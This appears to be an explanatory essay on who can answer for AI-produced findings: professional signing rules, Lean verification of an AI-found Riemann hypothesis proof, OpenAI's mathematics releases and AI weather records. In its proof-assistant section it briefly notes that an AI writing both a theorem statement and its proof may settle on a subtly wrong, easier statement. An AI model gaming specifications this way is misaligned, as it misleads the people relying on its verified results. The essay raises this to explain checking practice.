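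A body that signs before anyone understands a proof should therefore say so, name who is working on an explanation, and be ready to amend its statement if they find a problem. This is a realistic plan for a proof, because every step can be read. The survey has no good reason to expect that someone will eventually explain an essentially opaque model's 2% estimate, so it can't reasonably promise an explanation.

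## What do professions require of members who sign for other people's work?

Several professions have long had rules about how much signatories must know about work that others did. Auditors sign for accounts that include geologists' estimates of oil reserves, and engineers seal drawings that assistants made. The people who wrote these rules mostly had human assistants and experts in mind, so it is useful to examine how the rules apply to a finding made by AI.

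Suppose a company owns a toll bridge that hangs from two steel cables. It hires a software firm, whose AI system analyses the bridge's vibrations and predicts that the cables will stay safe for another 40 years. The firm can explain how it trained the system on recordings from other bridges and how it tested the results, but nobody can explain how the system gets from this bridge's vibrations to 40 years. Engineers can open a cable in a few places and inspect the wires. This would show how much the steel has corroded so far but would not settle how long it will last.

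The company's auditor, engineer and directors, its insurer's actuary, and an expert witness might all want to use the forecast, and different rules apply to each.

### Auditors

Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. The forecast of how long the cables will last matters to the bridge company's auditor because the company spreads their cost over their remaining life. If the cables are in the books at $80 million, the annual cost is $2 million if they have 40 years left and $8 million if they have ten.

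The international auditing standard ISA 620 lets auditors rely on experts in fields other than accounting and auditing, but they must first evaluate whether the expert is competent and objective. The latest amendments by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) list factors that affect how thorough this evaluation must be, including how much the audit depends on the expert's work, how likely the accounts are to be wrong on that point, and what the auditor knows of the expert's previous work.

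Auditors must also judge the work itself by asking whether its assumptions and methods are reasonable, its data are accurate, and its conclusion fits the other evidence. An auditor who could not value an office block can still ask why the valuer expects rents to rise by 3% a year. The US standard, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1210*, imposes similar duties.

People who read the accounts usually learn nothing about the expert. ISA 620 forbids auditors to mention one in a clean report unless the law requires it, because readers might think the expert shared responsibility for the audit opinion. The Financial Reporting Council's British version, *ISA (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)*, states that the auditor has "sole responsibility" for the opinion and that using an expert does not reduce it.

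The AI system cannot be the expert, because ISA 620 refers to an individual or organisation and AS 1210 to a "person (or firm)". The software firm could be an expert, but the bridge company chose and paid it, so the auditor would have to treat its forecast as part of the company's evidence. A careful auditor would therefore hire an independent bridge engineer. That engineer could not examine the assumptions inside the network, but could probably say whether 40 years is plausible for cables of this age and condition.

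That may be enough, because some error in accounts is acceptable. The yearly cost would be about $2.7 million if the cables lasted 30 years and $1.6 million if they lasted 50. If neither figure would change an investor's view of the company, the auditor can sign the accounts without anyone vouching that the cables will last exactly 40 years.

### Engineers

In the United States, each state licenses engineers, and an engineer may seal a plan only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also forbids engineers to sign plans whose preparation they did not direct and control. An engineer therefore may not seal a stranger's finished drawings just because they reviewed them and found no mistakes.

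Under North Carolina's rule on responsible charge, engineers can rely on assistants. NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* explains that they can also rely on subcontractors and other people they do not employ. But the engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. Training material from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), adds that they must have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, as well as at the end. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. This is close to the test of answerability, except that it applies before the engineer signs anything.

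The state's licensing board for engineers applies the same rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers remain completely responsible for the work however much of it AI did, and the board tells them to keep records of calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs.

The NSPE's ethics board considered a case where an engineer used AI to draft a report and a set of design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the design only at a high level, and the client found that dimensions did not line up and safety features were missing. The board did not object to AI drafting tools themselves, but it concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design. It did not think engineers had to tell clients they used AI unless a contract required it, since they do not announce their other software either.

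Engineers routinely seal designs that depend on commercial software whose code they have never read, but they know which equations the software solves and can work out by hand roughly how much load a beam should carry. If the program's answer is ten times larger, they will notice. Duede distinguished simulations from neural networks on the same grounds.

No engineer could properly seal the 40-year forecast, because no engineer has full professional knowledge of how it was produced. An engineer could seal a narrower conclusion. Suppose the engineer opens the cables at eight points, perhaps choosing some because the AI system flagged unusual vibrations there. If the wires are in good condition, the engineer might calculate that the cables will be strong enough for the next ten years. That conclusion would rest on measurements and a calculation the engineer can defend, even if the AI system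 was wrong about where to look.

In a position statement, NSPE (2023) proposed holding people who build or oversee safety-critical AI to the same standards as licensed engineers. This would give the public someone to question about the software. But a license would not make a developer any better able to explain the 40 years.

### Actuaries

Actuaries estimate the cost of future risks for insurers and pension funds, often with models that other people built. A pension actuary may use a software vendor's valuation system along with a healthcare actuary's forecast of medical costs. The US standard on models, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56), covers actuaries who are responsible for the output of somebody else's model.

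Under ASOP 56, actuaries who rely on a model built by others should make a reasonable attempt to understand what it was designed for, broadly how it works, which inputs matter most, and its main strengths and weaknesses. Actuaries with limited ability to get this information or understand how the model works may still sign, but they must disclose how far they relied on it. The standard therefore comes closer than the auditing or engineering rules to permitting a signature on opaque AI output.

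It also allows the actuary to disclaim some responsibility. Under ASOP 41, the profession's 2010 standard on communications, actuaries are responsible for what they report except where they state that they relied on another source and did not take responsibility for it. Auditors cannot do this. An actuary who discloses such reliance must still make a reasonable attempt to understand the model, and one who never asked the vendor a question has not done so.

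The bridge is insured for $500 million, and the AI system's results imply that its cables have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. The expected loss from cable failure is then $50,000 a year, but it rises to $500,000 if the true chance is one in 1,000. The insurer's actuary can present both figures, explain that nobody could fully evaluate the forecast, and recommend a premium with a margin for error.

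So the actuary could sign for the premium. The disclosure is useful to the insurer, which can decline the business, charge more or reconsider next year. Drivers on the bridge have no comparable choice, and disclosing a weakness in the forecast doesn't make the cables any safer. This seems a good reason for the engineer's rule to be stricter, although ASOP 56 doesn't make this distinction.

ASOP 56 has separate provisions for relying on models and relying on experts. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) also separates them in its practice note for pension actuaries. An AI system clearly belongs with the models. An actuary who called it an outside expert would falsely imply that someone had exercised professional judgement about this bridge.

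### Expert witnesses

American courts also let experts rely on other people's work. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an expert to base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field reasonably rely on that kind of material. A doctor who is not a radiologist can base a diagnosis on an X-ray. Under Rule 702, the side that calls the expert must show it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably.

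In *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), Dura wanted to prove that CTS had helped to pollute a group of wells in Elkhart, Indiana. Its expert, a hydrologist, relied on computer models of groundwater flow that colleagues at his consulting firm had built. He admitted that he was not an expert in them. The federal appeals court agreed with the trial judge that he should not testify. The court explained that experts can use assistants, but that a scientist cannot act as the "mouthpiece" of a scientist in another speciality. The modellers had used professional judgement, and the hydrologist could not defend their choices.

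In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a state laboratory analyst tested suspected drugs but left her job before the criminal trial. A colleague who had not done the tests described her notes to the jury and gave what the state called his independent opinion that the substances were drugs. The US Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the jury is hearing them as evidence of their truth. If the notes were also "testimonial", roughly meaning that the analyst made them for use in a prosecution, the defendant had a right to question her. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

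The ruling clearly limits what an expert may tell the jury. It is less clear whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without describing it. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), lower courts disagree, but most seem to think the ruling forbids this. The committee, which is chaired by a federal judge and proposes changes to the evidence rules, has postponed any change to Rule 703.

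*Smith* offers little help to a defendant facing AI output, because there is no absent analyst to call. Rule 702 may not help either if no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Someone who only typed the question could present the answer to a jury without being able to explain or defend it.

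Bellin would treat such answers as hearsay, meaning statements that somebody made outside the courtroom. Courts normally exclude hearsay but allow many exceptions, and Bellin thinks the existing framework would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies. The remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for questioning, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

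The committee preferred a new rule, Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the same standard as a human expert's opinion even when no expert presents it. It published a draft in August 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough and that the new one "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

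In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should in most cases find a system's method unproven if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The note makes an exception if an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

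The redraft is not law and may never become law. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether a rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Expert witnesses face little financial liability for their testimony. Opponents usually cannot sue them over it, and the side that called them bears most of the loss if the judge excludes it or the jury disbelieves it. But expert witnesses must answer hostile questions in public, which few other signatories have to do. Rule 703 generally keeps the jury from hearing inadmissible material that an expert relied on, but the other side can ask about it. The redrafted Rule 707 would also require advance notice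 of AI evidence so opponents could prepare.

Suppose one of the bridge's cables breaks after a ship hits a tower, and the company offers the forecast to show that the cables had been sound. A bridge engineer who only repeated the forecast would be a mouthpiece, like Dura's hydrologist. A scientist from the software firm would be a better witness, because they could explain how the firm trained the system and defend its tests. The scientist still could not explain why the system predicted 40 years for this bridge, so the judge would need to know whether the firm had tested it on similar bridges.

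### Directors who sell shares

Investment law asks less of some signers. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must usually file a registration statement, which most of its directors sign. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if an important statement in it was untrue or if it left out something that made it misleading. The company is liable however careful it was. Directors can defend themselves, but what they have to show depends on who prepared the part in question:

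- For an ordinary part, they must have made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the part was accurate.
- For a part prepared on the authority of an expert, they need only have had no reasonable grounds to believe that it was inaccurate.

Directors must also have been sincere in both cases, but they may accept the expert's part without investigating it, unless something looks wrong. In return, the law requires the expert to consent in writing to being named, and investors can sue the expert over that part.

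Courts apply the exception narrowly. In a 1968 case about BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys, some defendants argued that they could rely on the whole registration statement because lawyers had drafted it. The judge disagreed and allowed them to rely only on the figures that the auditors had certified.

The bridge company's directors would be well protected if a named engineer had concluded that the cables were safe for 40 years. An AI system cannot consent to being named and investors cannot sue it, so if the directors had only its forecast, they would still have a duty to investigate. They might ask the software firm to consent to being named. A court would then have to decide whether the firm legally qualified as an expert, a category that covers accountants, engineers, appraisers and others "whose profession gives authority" to their statements. Even if it did, the directors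 could not ignore an inspector's report of broken wires.

The directors also could not avoid the problem by writing that they *believed* the cables would last 40 years. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company formed it. Investors would reasonably assume that someone at the bridge company could assess the forecast. If nobody could, the directors would be bluffing, like the survey that signed an estimate its staff could not defend.

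### The missing expert

The rules differ on who is responsible. Auditors and engineers keep all the responsibility, actuaries can disclaim some, and directors can leave much of it with a named expert. How much responsibility signatories keep is partly tied to how much they must check. A director may examine very little because the expert has examined the matter and agreed to answer for it. An auditor is not allowed to mention the expert, and so has to look more closely. ASOP 56 is an exception because it lets an actuary understand a model poorly and warn the reader, even if no one else has agreed to answer for the model.

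The rules are generally written on the assumption that a competent person is responsible for the work and can answer questions about it. Auditors check an expert's qualifications because a qualified valuer can usually explain a forecast that rents will rise by 3%. Engineers supervise assistants who can explain their drawings. Even the redraft of Rule 707, which lawyers wrote with AI in mind, ordinarily requires an expert.

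With the bridge forecast, two people could each do part of the expert's job. A scientist at the software firm could explain how the system performed on other bridges. That scientist may know little about steel, so a bridge engineer could explain what weakens a cable, even without knowing how the network uses the vibrations. Together they could take responsibility for relying on the forecast, though not for the forecast itself. An organization that wanted to use the forecast could borrow the consent requirement from securities law and ask both of them to state in writing which part they vouch for. The firm's claims about accuracy would then be assurances to the organization's readers, who could take their questions to the firm.

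Separate statements would not be enough, because any mistake is likely to be one that takes both kinds of knowledge to notice. For example, the tests may have gone well because all the test bridges were inland, while this one stands beside the sea. The scientist may not know that salt speeds up corrosion, and the engineer may not know where the test bridges were. They would have to go through the list of test bridges together before either of them signed.

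## What can be signed for when a computer has checked the proof?

Nobody could vouch for the whole bridge forecast. In mathematics, a body can sometimes avoid this problem by having a computer check every step of a proof. It can then sign with much more confidence than any of the bridge company's professionals could, but only for a precisely worded claim, and people still have to read the wording.

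### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The Lean project began in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains its appeal to mathematicians, who are used to repairing one error in a proof only to uncover another. In a set of introductory slides, Lean's creator de Moura (2025) starts with odd numbers. An example along the same lines takes two lines of code:

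```
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem five_is_odd : IsOdd 5 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. In the second line, "IsOdd 5" is the statement and everything after ":=" is the proof. The proof supplies *k* = 2 and has Lean confirm by calculation that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. An author who typed 3 instead of 2 would get an error message, because 2 × 3 + 1 is 7.

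Serious proofs need far more steps than anyone would want to type, so authors, whether people or AI systems, use programs called tactics to fill in the details. Tactics can be complicated and full of bugs without letting an invalid proof through, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks whatever they produce. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules of logic. Most authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

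This leaves three things for people to confirm:

- *The formal statement means what its authors say it means.* This includes every definition that the statement uses.
- *The proof uses no extra assumptions.* An author can add an axiom, or type "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on, however deeply an author has buried them, so somebody only has to read the list.
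- *The kernel is sound*, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Kernels have had bugs, so careful checkers run several that different programmers wrote.

Software can do most of the work for the last two. The statement needs a reader who knows the subject.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an engineering firm wants a proof that no permitted load can exceed a bridge's strength. It defines the safety margin as strength minus load, both in whole tonnes, and asks an AI system to prove that the margin is never below zero. The system returns this:

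```
def margin (strength load : ℕ) : ℕ := strength - load
theorem always_safe (strength load : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ margin strength load := Nat.zero_le _
```

The kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem covers every strength and every load, so it seems to show that a bridge able to carry 100 tonnes is safe under a load of 140 tonnes.

The mistake is in the symbol ℕ, which stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. None of these is negative, so the margin can never be below zero, and Lean by convention evaluates 100 − 140 as 0. If the firm had used ℤ, which also includes the negative whole numbers, the margin would have been −40, and the theorem would have been false and could not have been proved.

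Ten more kernels would all have accepted the proof, but testing the statement on a single overloaded bridge would have exposed the problem. Whoever signs for a formal theorem should test the statement on cases with known answers, especially those it is supposed to rule out. This matters more when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because it may end up with a statement that is slightly wrong and much easier to prove.

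### Ninety-nine per cent certain

The best-known example of a computer check replacing human referees concerns the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of roughly 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

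The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the panel was "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it later either. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

The referees' 99% was an honest report of expert opinion, but nobody could say which part of the proof the remaining 1% of doubt came from, or how to remove it.

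Hales decided to have the whole argument checked formally. He and 21 colleagues finished the project in 2014 and published the result in 2017. They corrected a number of mistakes in the original text along the way, but the theorem held. The formal proof used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the argument and Isabelle for one large classification, so somebody had to confirm that the statement proved in one system was the same as the statement used in the other. The remaining doubt concerned a few definitions and statements that a specialist could read, rather than three gigabytes of calculation.

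### What the Lean community certified

The zeros of the zeta function, meaning the inputs at which it equals zero, control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis amounts to the following condition on every complex number *s*:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

So every zero has real part one half, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

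On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib declared that they "hereby certify" both the statement and the proof. Their announcement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have tailored them to this proof.

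1. *The statement is correct.* Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal 16 months earlier.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
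4. *The proof is valid.* Several kernels in different programming languages accepted it. For two of them there is even a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they never let an invalid argument through. The kernels read an exported list of proof steps, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Two mathematicians also published detailed records of their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. An altered file could have changed the definition of the zeta function while leaving the theorem looking the same. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran an independently written kernel on all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results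 depend on and found no errors. Both found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Sutherland and Rubinstein ran these checks using Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had found the proof. Rubinstein published the scripts, and other people got the same result on their own computers. Using this agent would be a serious weakness if readers had no choice but to trust its output.

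Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It supplies its own formal statements for these functions, so people have more to read. Artificial Wasteland's web essay *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines of statements and shows what each clause rules out. In two of them, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would let in real zeros that are not on the expected line.

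That slip would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. A more dangerous slip would have been a condition that accidentally excluded all the difficult zeros, because the proof could then have passed every kernel and shown almost nothing. The Lean community's certificate covers only the original hypothesis. A body that wanted to sign for the generalized version would have to get number theorists to read those lines, or cite people who had, such as Rubinstein, who explains why each of the release's five main theorems means what it should.

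On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. His university's computers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates the proof's code from the checking program, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The rewritten proof adds only a little to the already very strong case that the theorem is true, but it gives people a much better chance of finding out why it is true.

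### Answering for a proof nobody has followed

The Lean community announced "full confidence" in a proof whose argument its members had not followed. They could vouch for the statement, the list of axioms and the kernels, and could invite anyone who suspected a faulty kernel to write a new one. They did not claim to know why the hypothesis is true, and they ended the announcement by saying they looked forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

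The explanation was not yet complete. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. The guide reduces that inequality to 13 further claims but does not prove any of them outright.

The certifiers were in a much stronger position than the geological survey that relied on its AI system's general accuracy. The survey had the same evidence for all 400 of its estimates, so it could not pick out the 20 bad ones. The kernels checked this particular proof, so the certifiers' evidence did not depend on how well Claude had done on other problems.

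Whether people can read the proof also matters less than one might expect. Around the time of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had found what they believed were problems in it. A scientific body could reasonably have signed for the 17 million lines, which nobody had read, and declined to sign for Masullo's readable draft.

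In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. The company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness", although its system had produced the arguments. The promise is clear, but the system also wrote the formal versions, so a good signatory would want to know who had compared each Lean statement with its manuscript.

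A paper from the same month, Claude (2026), names Anthropic's model as its only author. A note on the first page attributes "the argument and its verification" to the model, while two people "take responsibility for its communication". If an AI system cannot be answerable, then under this wording nobody is answerable for whether the result is correct. The two people had independently re-derived the argument, and a colleague had organised a Lean version, so they seem to have had good grounds for promising more than they did.

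### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more mathematics with much weaker assurances. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

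OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results and promised to add more as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes the repository's introduction as saying that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 because of one sign error, a plus that should have been a minus or the reverse. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The other 719 manuscripts stayed in the repository, and OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts within days.

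The two dependent papers may have contained no mistakes of their own. Suppose each of three proofs has an independent 10% chance of containing an error, and two of them rely on the third. The chance that a dependent proof is sound is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, not 90%. The failures also tend to occur together, since an error in the shared construction invalidates all three proofs. A body that signed for the three papers as if their risks were unrelated would underestimate its chance of having to withdraw all three.

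A Lean check would have dealt with both problems. The kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. In an ordinary manuscript, a citation looks the same whether or not the cited result is sound. In Lean, the dependent papers would have needed either a complete proof of the construction or a placeholder, and any placeholder would have appeared in the list of assumptions for every theorem built on it.

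A formal check also protects a signatory from the false successes that accumulate when a system tries many problems. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems, solves 90, and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 910. About 18 of its 108 apparent solutions, or one in six, are then wrong. The share rises as the problems get harder, because there are fewer real solutions and more opportunities for false ones. These figures are invented, and the true share of errors in OpenAI's unformalised results could be much lower or higher. For solutions with a Lean proof of the right statement, the number of failed attempts makes no difference.

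OpenAI deserves some credit for responding quickly. It had published rules for revising papers, and finding and correcting errors is part of being answerable. But a society that endorsed the whole collection on 6 October would have vouched for at least three papers that were known to be unsound by the following evening. It would have done better to endorse only the formalised theorems whose statements its members had read.

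It should also have specified which files it meant. Sutherland's records include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that states the Riemann theorems. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. If an endorsement quotes the code, it won't accidentally cover a later version.

### Why most findings have no certificate

A proof assistant can check a theorem because definitions fully specify everything the theorem is about. For example, the definitions of "5" and "odd" are enough to decide whether 5 is odd. Most scientific findings depend on facts that no definition can supply, such as whether a sensor was working or a patient took the pills.

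Scientists can still prove things about their calculations. A geological survey could prove that its software correctly computes a 2% chance of strong shaking from a given set of fault records. The proof would still be valid if geologists had missed a fault, because it would not show that the records are complete. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the kernel reliably checks the artefact, but somebody has to connect the artefact to the claim.

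Some claims are difficult to state formally. No one has written down a definition of "this scan shows a tumour" in terms of the brightness of each pixel, which is largely why people train neural networks for the job. Even a well-defined claim about the world usually goes further than the evidence for it. If a drug helped 900 out of 1,000 patients, it does not logically follow that it will help 90% of next year's patients, or any of them. A statistician can prove a theorem about how likely a misleading sample is, but only by assuming that the patients in the trial were a random sample of the people who will take the drug.

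A short program can sometimes confirm a historical fact. Valsorda could use one to confirm the origin of the NIST seeds because the right starting time reproduces the published seeds. Few facts about earthquakes or medicines can be checked this way.

For the bridge, an engineer could use Lean to prove that if each wire is at least 5 mm thick today and loses at most 0.1 mm a year, it will be at least 4 mm thick in ten years. This proof is trivial and nobody needs to doubt it, but the actual rate of loss depends on salt, paint and rain. If the 0.1 mm limit comes from an AI system, the proof is no evidence for it, and the company would have to check how often the system's earlier corrosion forecasts were right.

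## What does a good track record justify?

The bridge company could check how accurate the system's earlier corrosion forecasts were even if nobody understood the network. If the system predicted ten years ago that another bridge's cable wires would lose 1 mm by now, an engineer can open the cables and measure the wires.

### Claims that anyone can test later

Goldman explains how such checks can support claims that nobody can check yet. He calls a statement esoteric if novices cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. A statement can change from one to the other over time. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only an expert can assess it, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is true.

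If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that this person has a method they lack, even if they don't know what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when a question has very many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions are less convincing. If 64 people each guess the answers to six such questions, on average one person will get all six right.

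A track record best supports an untested claim when that claim is of the same kind as the tested ones. Ten correct eclipse predictions are an excellent reason to believe an astronomer's eleventh, but a weaker reason to believe the same astronomer about the age of the universe, which depends on different data and methods. A novice may not realise how different they are. So although a body can learn from a track record without understanding the AI system, it needs to know something about the subject to judge which new claims the record supports.

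### What 300 clean results show

Suppose a body checks *n* of a system's past findings and they are all correct. If the system's true error rate is *p*, and each finding is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

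The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean results, the bound is 3/300, so the body can say that the error rate is at most 1%. With 30, it can say only that the rate is at most 10%, and it would need 3,000 to say that the rate is at most 0.1%.

The 95% means that if the true error rate were above 1%, a run of 300 clean results would occur less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A record with a few errors is still useful, but the upper bound rises to about 1.6% with one error in 300 and 2.1% with two.

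All of this assumes that new findings resemble the checked ones. Suppose the system gets 1% of familiar problems wrong, and the body's 300 checks all happened to be on familiar problems. Then 10% of the new work is of an unfamiliar kind, on which the system is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is now

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%,$$

nearly three times what the body has told its readers. In a batch of 1,000 findings, 29 are wrong, and 20 of those are among the 100 unfamiliar ones.

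If the body can recognise the unfamiliar findings, it can leave them unsigned and its error rate returns to 1%. Checking a few of them first would not be reliable, because a system with a 20% error rate still gets ten in a row right about 11% of the time. The body could instead check a random sample of the batch it is about to sign, but it would then be relying on a spot check rather than a track record.

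### Weather forecasts

AI weather models have unusually good records because their forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many countries' weather services rely on, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into official use on 25 February 2025. It runs alongside an older physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported at the launch that AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, while using about a thousandth of the energy.

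AIFS is not better at everything. ECMWF also runs an "ensemble" version, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* uses weather station measurements to compare the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. The AI ensemble was better on temperature however far ahead it forecast, and on daily rainfall in the first half of the forecast period, but the physics-based ensemble was better on wind speed. A weather service could therefore cite this record to support the AI system's temperature forecasts, but not to justify replacing physics-based wind forecasts.

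The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) is responsible for forecasts that people use to decide whether to evacuate. Every six hours it predicts the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds, up to five days ahead. It first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025, though people still issue the official forecast. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) explains that the NHC and its partners tested the models before using them for any operational decision, and that forecasters then began to use them as guidance during the season.

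Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, compared the official forecasts with those of the available models. Google DeepMind's AI model, averaged over many runs, did very well:

| 2025 season | Storm track | Wind strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better than the NHC from 12 to 72 hours ahead | NHC better at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise |
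| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind better than the NHC from 48 to 120 hours ahead | DeepMind the best single model up to 48 hours; regional hurricane models better after that |

The DeepMind model also did well on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 and was hard to predict because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed widely. NOAA, the agency that runs the NHC, reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than any other single model's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that in 2026, up to 6 September, the DeepMind model had the most accurate track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the NHC's.

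The second season matters more than the number of forecasts might suggest. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but for only 13 storms. If a model's estimate of the winds steering a storm is wrong, several forecasts in a row will probably be wrong too, so the 240 results provide much less evidence than 240 independent ones would.

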